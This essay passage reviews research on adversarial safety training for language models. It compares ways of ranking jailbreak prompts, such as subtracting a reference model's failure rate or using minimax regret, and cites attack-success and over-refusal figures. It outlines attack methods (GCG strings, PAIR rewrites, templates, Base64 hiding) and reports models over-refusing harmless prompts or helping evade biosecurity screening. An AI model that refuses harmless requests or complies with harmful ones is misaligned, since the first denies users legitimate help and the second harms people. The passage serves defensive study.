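Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small open models. They measured attack success on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, with four methods:

- **Direct request:** the plain request.
- **Zero-shot:** a rewrite by another language model.
- **Few-shot:** a rewrite by a language model that has seen five successful attacks.
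- **GCG:** an algorithm that searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request.

For the harmlessness win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model. MT-Bench scores general ability out of 10, and XSTest measures over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts.

Besides plain DPO, they tested two variants of their own method. One replaced the attack score with a reward model's rating and the other never trained the attacker. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

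| | Original | DPO | Reward-model score | Untrained attacker | Full APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (%) | 56.3 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Zero-shot (%) | 46.3 | 33.0 | 23.3 | 30.5 | 16.0 |
| Few-shot (%) | 43.8 | 33.8 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 23.8 |
| GCG (%) | 67.5 | 58.8 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Harmlessness win rate (%) | 50.0 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.85 | 6.88 | 6.53 | 6.59 |
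| XSTest refusals (%) | 20.0 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 31.6 | 40.9 |

Full APL resisted three of the four attacks best. It also refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original model, so some of the improvement probably came from refusing more prompts of every kind. That can't explain all of it, because the reward-model variant refused almost as many harmless prompts as full APL but complied with twice as many direct harmful requests.

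The comparison with plain DPO is not entirely fair, because DPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$ while the best APL model used $\beta = 0.01$ for its own training. A lower $\beta$ lets a model move further from its starting point, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, lower values consistently made the trained model more harmless. Both variants also used 0.01, so they make better comparisons. The large gap between full APL and the variant with an untrained attacker suggests that training the attacker helped.

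Llama-3-8B was much safer to begin with, and most of the differences there were small. Few-shot attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time after APL, compared with 15.0% after DPO and 17.5% before either method. On the other three attacks, APL was at most 2.5 points better than DPO. The two had the same over-refusal rate, 45.6%, and nearly the same MT-Bench score.

None of these comparisons isolates the subtraction. The reward-model variant comes closest, but it differs from full APL both in having no reference term and in relying on a separate scorer. Wang and colleagues did vary $\alpha$ on its own, on Mistral-7B. Helpfulness here is a win rate against the original model, corrected for the length of the answers:

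| Baseline weight α | Harmlessness win rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absolute) | 75.0 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.7 | 47.8 |
| 0.2 | 83.3 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| 0.6 | 73.3 | 45.4 |
| 1 (fully relative) | 65.0 | 48.7 |

Large amounts of subtraction appear to do harm, but the evidence that a little helps is weak. Each harmlessness figure comes from only 60 prompts, and 0.2 beat 0 by just five of them. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The values on either side, 0.1 and 0.4, both did worse than no subtraction, and it is hard to see why a real benefit would appear only between them. The 0.2 setting was also the best of six, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate its lead.

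Wang and colleagues also tested a score based on SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, and it too reached 83.3%. They report HarmBench results only for their chosen setting, so we don't know whether subtraction affected attack success.

The fully relative score had the lowest win rate of the six, below plain DPO's 71.7%. With 60 prompts this could also be chance, but the result doesn't support full subtraction. The same model kept the highest helpfulness score, as we might expect if safety training had changed it less.

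### What subtraction removes

Better evidence for subtracting a baseline comes from ordinary machine learning. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, picked training examples by the current model's loss minus a second model's loss. In their controlled experiments, the overwhelming majority of the highest-loss examples were mislabelled. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so subtraction moves it down the ranking. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels, their method reached the target accuracy in one-eighteenth of the steps that random selection needed.

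In safety training, a judge's mistakes play the role of wrong labels. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built an automatic search for prompts that draw unsafe answers. The search maximized the probability that a reward model would classify the answer as unsafe. It found real jailbreaks, but also prompts so unlike ordinary text that they fooled the reward model as well. If the same reward model had graded a reference model's answers to those prompts, it would probably have misjudged them too, and the errors would have largely cancelled in the comparison.

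Subtracting the reference model's failure rate removes a judge's error only when the prompt causes the error. If the judge wrongly objects to a phrase that only the current model uses, the reference model's answers pass and the whole error stays in the difference between the two failure rates.

Subtracting the reference model's score removes shared difficulty in the same way. An attacker trained on relative scores would earn little reward for sending more requests like the one for deeply nested JSON.

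Subtraction is less useful in APL than it was for Mindermann and colleagues. Their second model had already trained on similar data, so its high loss on an example suggested that no model could learn much from it. APL's reference model has not had the safety training in question, so its failure on a prompt may only reflect the lack of that training.

### What it misses

Before training, Mistral-7B complied with 56% of plain harmful requests. With that model as the reference, full subtraction discounts the weaknesses the training is supposed to fix. Stronger models also commonly share weaknesses, since GPT-Red had at least some success against every model Wallace and colleagues trained it on.

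Comparing the current model with a reference can lead the attacker to pick a rewrite on which the current model still does well, as two invented rewrites show. On rewrite P, the reference model's log-odds of the worse answer are 5 and the current model's are 2. Training has helped, but the current model is still about seven times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one. On rewrite Q, the reference model's log-odds are −5 and the current model's are −3. Training has done some damage, but the current model is still about 20 times as likely to give the better answer. At $\alpha = 1$, P scores −3 and Q scores 2, so the attacker picks Q. At $\alpha = 0.2$, P scores 1 and Q scores −2, so the attacker picks P. The order changes at $\alpha = 0.5$.

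The DPO loss has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues prove that the current model prefers the better answer only when the loss is at most $-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference model's log-odds of the worse answer. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on P has fallen to 0.55, but it must fall to 0.47 before the model prefers the better answer. The loss on Q has risen to 0.80, although the model already gets Q right. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model on HH-RLHF with DPO, the loss fell steadily, but at the best checkpoint the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start.

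One remedy is to also require a minimum score on the target model itself. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of the same form to attack reward models instead of chat models. It trains an attacker to produce answers that the target reward model rates highly and a second one rates poorly. The attacker's reward is the target's rating minus the second rating, which is multiplied by a weight that is usually above 1. But the attacker gets this reward only if the target's rating is above that of a typical ordinary answer.

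They also measured the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and answer quality. It was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the answers their attacker had found, where the disagreement was much larger. A small relative score may likewise carry very little information.

For chat models, a floor might require the current model to at least lean towards the worse answer. That would rule out Q, so P would be chosen. The floor would not change the order of the prompts above it, so at $\alpha = 1$ a serious weakness that both models share would still rank below a milder one that only the current model has.

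## Choosing the reference model

A prompt can score high against one reference model and below zero against another, so developers who use the relative rule must decide which model to subtract. The reference serves as a control group. To see what subtraction does, split each model's failure rate into a part that the two models share and a part of its own:

$$f_{\text{cur}}(x) = c(x) + u_{\text{cur}}(x), \qquad f_{\text{ref}}(x) = c(x) + u_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

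The shared part $c(x)$ then drops out:

$$V_{\text{rel}}(x) = u_{\text{cur}}(x) - u_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Besides shared difficulty and the judge's mistakes, the shared part includes the effects of any gap in data that both models trained on. A close relative of the current model usually shares more with it than an unrelated model does, so more cancels. These are the main candidates (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training):

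| Reference | Question the score answers | What cancels | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint before safety training | What did this training worsen? | Weaknesses that the safety training left as they were | Weaknesses that it should have fixed and didn't |
| The previous release | What regressed? | Flaws passed on from one release to the next | Old flaws that nobody has fixed |
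| A second model trained the same way | What is peculiar to this run? | Effects of the data and the training method | Flaws that the method produces every time |
| An average over many models | What is unusual here? | Difficulty that most models share | Weaknesses common to the whole field |

### How much related models share

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much cancels between two models, depending on how closely related they are. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to answer questions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, Chang and colleagues took three 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. They post-trained each one twice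 on the same examples, shuffled differently, which produced 150 models in total.

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. A judge model marked which answers were refusals, and the share of non-refusals served as the failure rate. Chang and colleagues then computed the correlation between each pair of models across the prompts, corrected for sampling noise so that two identical models would score 1. (A correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that fails 10 points more often on every prompt still correlates perfectly with the other.)

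| What the two models share, besides the post-training method | Correlation | Carry-over of the most effective tenth | Chance that a prompt with a failure rate of at least 0.9 also reaches 0.9 on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

Chang and colleagues calculated the carry-over figures from the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often. They divided the other model's average failure rate on those prompts by the first model's. They used half of the first model's answers to select the prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate, so that chance failures during selection would not inflate that rate.

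Most of the prompts that the absolute rule ranks highest therefore make related models fail too. If we subtracted the failure rate of another run on the same data, the average score of the top tenth of prompts would fall to about 7% of its original value.

The ranking of attacks is much less stable. The prompts included 91 attack templates, which are prewritten texts that disguise any request an attacker inserts. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs post-trained separately from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other 2.2% of the time if both models came from the same run and 25.3% of the time if they came from different runs.

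Much of the agreement between separate runs arises because some templates are strong and some requests are hard to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated and removed both effects, leaving only the effect of particular pairings of template and request. The correlation between runs on the same data then fell to 0.421, while the correlation between two post-trainings of one run was still 0.946. So a second run shares much of the current model's general vulnerability to strong templates and hard-to-refuse requests, but far less of its vulnerability to specific pairings.

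Even the same seed doesn't reproduce a run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic grew until the original and rerun models correlated at only 0.844 on average.

Part of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each model registers a prompt as something to refuse. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues changed the strength of one internal signal linked to refusal to match its strength in a model from another run. This raised the correlation between the two models about halfway to the near-perfect correlation found within a run.

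The main limits are that the models have at most 1 billion parameters and all come from one family of pretraining runs with one post-training method. The same gap appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, and in human labels of answers from four models. But deployed models are far larger and have had much more safety training, so the exact correlations may not carry over to them.

### A second model, or many

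The correlations tell us how much of a score survives subtraction. If the failure rates of both models vary equally across prompts, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of the difference is:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

For the 1-billion-parameter models, $\sigma$ was about 34 percentage points without sampling noise. The typical difference is then about 6 points between two post-trainings of one run, 21 points between two runs on the same data, and 23 points between two runs on different data.

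With 20 answers from each model, sampling error alone adds about 12 points to the difference between their scores. The relative score would therefore be mostly noise if the reference model were a second post-training of the same pretraining run. It would also hide the weaknesses peculiar to that run, because both models share them and they cancel. To find those weaknesses, developers need a reference model from a different pretraining run.

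Repeating a pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours on one H200 chip, compared with about 30 for a post-training run, and the difference is far larger in absolute terms for a commercial model. Using an existing model from elsewhere avoids that computation. Changing the pretraining data lowered the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779, but those models still had the same design and post-training. The released model OLMo 2 1B, which had nearly the same post-training but quite different pretraining, had an average correlation of only 0.636 with the 150 models. A model from another company could differ even more, in which case less of the shared difficulty would cancel.

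A single reference also brings quirks of its own. A high relative score can mean that the current model is unusually weak on a prompt or that the reference is unusually strong on it. When both models come from the same recipe, each accounts for half of the variation in the score. Averaging the failure rates of $n$ separately trained references shrinks their part, and the variance of the difference becomes:

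$$\sigma^2(1-r)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The 1 in the last bracket comes from the current model and the $1/n$ from the references. With three references, three quarters of the variation comes from the current model.

Averaging several reference models is clearly better for finding what is unusual about the current model. But a single, unusually strong reference is useful too, because its refusal shows that a model can avoid the failure, and averaging it with weaker models obscures that.

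### The checkpoint before safety training

Subtracting the starting checkpoint's failures shows where safety training did damage, and sometimes it does. *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. It also follows an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu 3 through its training. The attacks are GCG's odd character strings, a set of eight templates, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. An attack counts as successful if at least one of ten tries draws an unsafe answer:

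| Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |
| Tülu 3, before post-training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tülu 3, final | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The extra safety training made Qwen3-4B much harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Templates also got unsafe answers about cybercrime and other illegal activities from the safety-trained version with less compute than from the original.

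With Qwen3-4B as the reference, the attack scores of the safety-trained version are 31 for GCG, −3 for templates and −23 for PAIR. The relative rule therefore ranks the GCG regression first, while the absolute rule would rank it last because GCG has the lowest success rate of the three. The relative rule also ranks PAIR last, although PAIR still succeeds three times out of four.

*Risk Under Pressure* attributes the GCG result to a mismatch between the safety training, which used attacks in ordinary language, and GCG, which produces strings that look nothing like ordinary language. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model weaker.

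Extra training of any kind may be part of the reason. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless material such as school mathematics problems. The training method made little difference to attack success rates when the amount of training was small, but with more training the rates rose fastest under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They rose much more slowly under methods that limit how much the model can change or that contrast safe answers with unsafe ones. To find out how much of the damage to Qwen3-4B came from the safety training itself, we would need a third copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks, like the control copies that Gupta and colleagues trained.

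It is also hard to say which checkpoint counts as "before safety training." Tülu 3 gets most of its safety examples during supervised fine-tuning and resists attacks best right after that stage. Its resistance weakens in the later stages, which mostly teach other things. Chang and colleagues measured the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, which goes through a similar series of stages. It failed to refuse 25% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 39% after DPO and 43% in its final form. For both models, the checkpoint just after supervised fine-tuning is a more informative reference than the one before any post-training.

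### The previous release

Companies often compare a new model with the one it replaces, partly because both are already available. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies *negative flips*, questions that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. If we replace "correct" with "safe" and take one answer from each model, a negative flip is a prompt with the highest possible relative score, 1 − 0 = 1.

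Negative flips are common even when the new model is better overall. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested updates on 500 short programming problems. They counted 121 to 296 of these as solved by the old model, and found 17 to 40 negative flips among them in each update. These tests measure ability, not safety, but they show that a model's average score can improve even when it fails many problems the old model solved. The flips were not simply the questions on which the old model was least sure, so developers cannot find them by looking at the old model alone.

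Safety sometimes regresses too. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that a version without the separate classifiers that normally screen biological requests rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening, although comparable early versions of other models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so comparing only finished products would have missed the problem.

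*GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on an OpenAI prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This happened even though OpenAI had adversarially trained both models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

The choice of reference release can determine whether a change counts as a regression. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3, 2025, and reported that the update reduced unwanted responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also reports that the model's successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on a test of *emotional reliance*, meaning users' unhealthy dependence on the model, but better than the August version. A developer comparing it only with the August version would have found no regression on that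 test.

Chang and colleagues' correlation of 0.984 suggests that two releases built on the same pretraining run would fail on nearly the same prompts, leaving little after subtraction, but only if their safety training is also the same. When they replaced the safety examples with a similar number from other public datasets, models from the same run correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.558. They had predicted a correlation above 0.811, and concluded that their main result holds only for fixed post-training.

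Almost all of the drop came from WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on prompts built from attack templates. The original safety data included WildJailbreak's training examples and the replacement did not, which probably explains the difference. The experiment covers one set of pretraining data and one replacement, so 0.558 is not a general estimate. Still, when a company changes its safety data between releases, much of the relative score is likely to reflect that change. This makes the score useful for checking whether the new data has undone something the model learned from the old data, but much less useful for finding quirks of a training run.

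A comparison with the previous release cannot reveal failures that the two models share. One remedy is to keep the prompts from past failures and require every new model to resist them, whether or not its predecessor did. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra this way, using jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. This standard is absolute, but it covers only prompts from past failures, so it catches old weaknesses that return and misses new ones.

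### References that make the current model look safe

A weak reference model can make a serious regression look like progress. Templates succeeded against the final Tülu 3 on 90% of requests. Subtracting the 100% success rate from before post-training gives a score of −10, an apparent improvement. But the success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 50%, and subtracting that gives a score of 40.

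A reference that failed on every prompt every time would subtract 1 from every failure rate. The order of the prompts would not change, so the relative rule would pick the same ones as the absolute rule, but a developer who trained only on prompts with positive scores would have none to use. A reference that refused everything would subtract 0, which would not change the order either. However, every failure of the current model would then seem specific to that model, including harmless answers that the judge wrongly marked as failures.

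A reference that is weak only in some places distorts the ranking more, because it lowers the rank of only the weaknesses it shares with the current model, like prompt A in the table of four prompts. A reference can also look safe simply because it lacks ability. Some jailbreaks hide the request in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. A small model that can't decode the request can't give a harmful answer, so part of the relative score would measure how much more capable the current model is.

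Relative vulnerability doesn't show a weakness that the reference model shares with the model being trained, even when the reference is capable. Closely related models often share weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model inherit vulnerabilities from it. If the reference is that pretrained model or another model fine-tuned from it, the inherited vulnerabilities would tend to cancel out in the comparison.

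More distant reference models share fewer flaws with the current model, but even models from separate pretraining runs share some. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an average of 6.8% of the prompts broke all six models trained on the same data at least nine times in ten. Only about 0.5% did so across 75 models, one from each pretraining run, though part of that drop is because it is harder for a prompt to break 75 models than six. The roughly 16 remaining prompts would score near zero or below against any of those models or their average, even though they break the current model almost every time.

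Developers who can afford several references could subtract the lowest failure rate among them instead of the average:

$$V(x) = f_{\text{cur}}(x) - \min_k f_{\text{ref},k}(x)$$

If the score subtracts the lowest vulnerability among several references, a weakness stays hidden only if every reference has it. This minimum is more sensitive to chance variation in sampling. It also favours references that refuse too much, so developers would have to check that the safest reference still answers harmless requests. Adding better references moves the score towards one that subtracts the vulnerability of the best achievable answer.

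## Using the best achievable answer as the reference

With enough good references, the lowest failure rate among them approaches that of the best answer any model could give. Decision theorists call the shortfall from the best achievable result *regret*. Write $U(\pi;x)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$ on a task $x$. A policy is any rule for choosing what to do, so a chat model is a policy and each prompt is a task. The regret of the policy on that task is:

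$$R(\pi;x)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi';x)-U(\pi;x)$$

Regret is never negative. It is zero when no policy could have done better, however low the score.

### Two adversaries

Suppose an adversary picks the tasks that a policy trains on. We could reward the adversary for finding tasks with the lowest score, or for finding tasks with the largest regret. The best policy against each adversary solves a different problem:

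$$\max_\pi\,\min_x\,U(\pi;x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_\pi\,\max_x\,R(\pi;x)$$

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a small example of how far apart the answers can be. I have added the regrets:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Regret on task 1 | Regret on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle policy | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
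| Capable policy | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The idle policy's lowest score is 0 and the capable policy's is −1, so the lowest-score rule selects the idle policy. This choice gives up 100 points on task 1 to gain one point on task 2, where no policy can do well. The largest regret is 100 for the idle policy and 1 for the capable policy, so the regret rule selects the capable policy, which is the sensible choice.

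The lowest-score rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Leonard Savage objected that the rule was far too pessimistic and that in some problems it would lead people to act the same way however much evidence they collected. Savage applied the rule to the shortfall instead, which gives *minimax regret*.

Dennis and colleagues brought this distinction into reinforcement learning. They wanted to train agents in simulated worlds, such as mazes, without designing each world by hand. The usual method, domain randomization, draws the worlds at random. The alternative was to have an adversary design them and reward it for lowering the agent's score. In a maze, the adversary can do that by walling off the goal, but then the agent learns nothing because its actions don't affect its score.

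Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent on the adversary's side. The adversary places the walls, the goal and the starting point, and both agents try the maze several times. The adversary's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. If the goal is out of reach, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. It earns more from a maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Because faster solutions score higher, the most rewarding maze is the easiest such maze, so the mazes start simple and get harder as the first agent improves.

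If we replace the scores with rates of safe answers, this reward is close to the relative score, $f_{\text{cur}}(x)-f_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Unlike the relative score's reference, PAIRED's reference keeps training to do well on whatever the adversary builds. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret if neither side can improve and the adversary and second agent are jointly doing as well as they can, but real training may never settle at that point.

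They tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved (%) | Maze solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest-score adversary | 10 | 0 |
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once Dennis and colleagues stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the lowest-score adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable.

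### The mouse and the cheese

Regret can also expose a policy that has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will look well trained until the cheese is somewhere else. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

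A chat model that refuses harmless requests because they contain alarming words has gone wrong in a similar way.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and call a maze *revealing* if a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly can score more than $d$ below the best possible score there. In the other mazes, pursuing the corner perfectly also earns the best possible score. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ be the shares of revealing mazes in training and in later use, and suppose training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of its objective.

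The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average score. If $p_{\text{train}}\le\varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the corner everywhere and whose average score in later use satisfies:

$$U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-p_{\text{deploy}}\,d$$

For example, suppose 1% of training mazes are revealing and training stops once the mouse's average score is within 0.02 of the best achievable. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 point in each revealing maze, or 0.01 on average across all mazes, so it meets this threshold. If 90% of later mazes are revealing and $d$ is 0.5, its average score is then more than 0.45 below the best achievable. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

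The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the worst-case regret. Every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum satisfies:

$$U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

The proof starts from the fact that the mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy could in principle act optimally in every maze and have zero regret everywhere. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any maze, and so on average over any mixture of mazes. In the example, the adversary would choose revealing mazes, where the corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.5, which exceeds the 0.02 allowed.

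Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under every possible mixture of mazes must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. But the guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary can build, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the revealing ones. For chat models, the second assumption means that the judge makes no mistakes on the strangest prompts, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to find.

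### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two adversaries that store the levels (individual mazes) with the highest estimated regret. The simpler adversary, PLR, replays stored levels. ACCEL also makes small edits to them to produce similar levels. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Random sampling trained mice to seek the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels put the cheese elsewhere. Both regret-based methods trained mice to seek the cheese when only 1% of levels did, and some versions succeeded with a much smaller share. These methods took about twice the computing time for the same number of training steps, because they also had to run levels just to estimate regret. In a related task, random sampling still did not match them when given more than seven times as many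 steps.

To measure regret, the adversary needs the best achievable score on each level. In one version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed this score exactly with a maze-solving algorithm. With these exact scores, ACCEL taught the right goal in all three of their tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But exact solutions rarely exist outside toy problems, so they also tested estimating the best achievable score by the highest score the mouse had achieved on the level during training.

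That estimate failed badly in the third task, Keys and Chests. The mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests, which earn the reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is a good habit. The revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the same habit wastes time. With so few chests, the mouse rarely gets a high score on a revealing level by luck, so its highest score so far is well below what is achievable and the estimated regret is too low. ACCEL filled its stock with the wrong levels and produced worse mice than random sampling did. It also copies and edits levels, which made the error worse by multiplying the levels the estimate favored.

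In an appendix, the researchers gave the same adversaries the lowest-score objective instead. In theory, this objective permits goal misgeneralization whenever some level has a low best score. If the cheese is unreachable in even one maze, every policy has a worst score of zero, so the corner-seeking mouse ties with the perfect one. In the experiments, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's stock were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The mice did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

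### The same subtraction for labelled data

In supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer, the counterpart of regret is *reducible holdout loss*. This is the score behind the experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, who subtracted a second model's loss to keep mislabelled examples out of training. They derived it by asking which single example $(x,y)$ would most improve the model's predictions on a separate set of data, the holdout set $H$. Let $D$ be the data that the model has already trained on, and let $L(y\mid x;D)$ be the loss on the example after that training, meaning minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the label $y$. Bayes' rule turns the question into a subtraction:

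$$\text{improvement on }H=L(y\mid x;D)-L(y\mid x;D,H)$$

The second term is the loss that would remain after also learning from the holdout set. Updating it after every step would take a lot of compute, so Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with the loss of a small model trained once, on the holdout set alone. They call this the irreducible loss, since it estimates how well a model can predict the label without training on that example.

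A photograph of a frog labelled "truck" has a high irreducible loss, because nothing in other photographs would lead a model to call a frog a truck. A correctly labelled frog has a low irreducible loss, so it stays near the top of the ranking if the current model gets it wrong.

To measure how much this matters, Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in two collections of small photographs. These are the final accuracies, in percent:

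| Photographs | Highest loss | Random choice | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, original labels | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| 10 classes, 10% changed | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| 100 classes, original labels | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| 100 classes, 10% changed | 4 | 50 | 60 |

On the ten-class dataset, choosing the highest-loss examples worked nearly as well as subtraction when the labels were clean, but very badly when a tenth of them were wrong.

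Even a weak holdout model was useful. On the clothing photographs, one with 62% accuracy helped another model reach 72%. A weak reference can be enough to detect a label that makes no sense, but it provides little information about the best achievable result.

The method also skips rare examples. The holdout set contains few of them, so the holdout model does badly on them and the subtraction lowers their rank. That is reasonable if the goal is high accuracy on typical photographs. But attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts, so a developer who used the method for safety training would need plenty of rare attacks in the reference model's training data.

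*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) adapted the subtraction to agents that relearn from stored experiences. The reference is a slightly outdated copy of the agent's own network, which many such agents keep anyway. Experiences that are pure noise have a high loss under both networks, so they score low, while experiences the agent has recently forgotten score high. The method beat selection by loss alone across four groups of benchmarks. But an outdated copy doesn't show what is achievable. Right after the copy is updated, it is identical to the current network and every score is zero, as in the first round of Adversarial Preference Learning at full baseline weight.

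### A language model's own best answer

For an open-ended prompt, nobody knows the best achievable score. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from the model's own answers. Its method, eva, samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The estimated regret is the gap between the best and the worst score. Eva is more likely to select prompts with larger gaps, and a language model then writes new variations on the selected prompts. The model being trained learns from the resulting prompts to prefer its best answer to its worst.

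Ye and colleagues tested several ways of choosing prompts with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. All of them started from a model that had already completed one round of DPO. The results are win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests:

| Prompts favored | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before the extra round) | 51.6 |
| Smallest gap between best and worst answer | 52.3 |
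| Largest variance in reward | 54.8 |
| Lowest average reward | 56.7 |
| No preference (uniform choice) | 57.5 |
| Highest average reward | 58.5 |
| Largest gap between best and worst answer | 60.1 |

Favoring prompts with the lowest average reward is the closest method here to the absolute rule, and it did slightly worse than choosing at random. The regret estimate did best. Reversing it, to favor prompts on which all the answers are about equally good, removed nearly all the benefit of the extra round.

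I put more weight on that last result than on the order of the others. With 500 requests, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 3 percentage points if we treat them as independent. The regret estimate beat the lowest-reward rule by 3.4 points here, and by only 0.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general helpfulness. The poor result for variance is also a problem, because variance is another measure of how much the answers differ. It may have done worse because squaring the differences concentrates the choice on a few extreme prompts. None of these tests measured safety.

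The estimate also tends to understate regret, as the one in Keys and Chests does. If every sampled answer is bad, the gap is small and the estimated regret is close to zero, even when a much better answer exists. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to shrink as the model improves.

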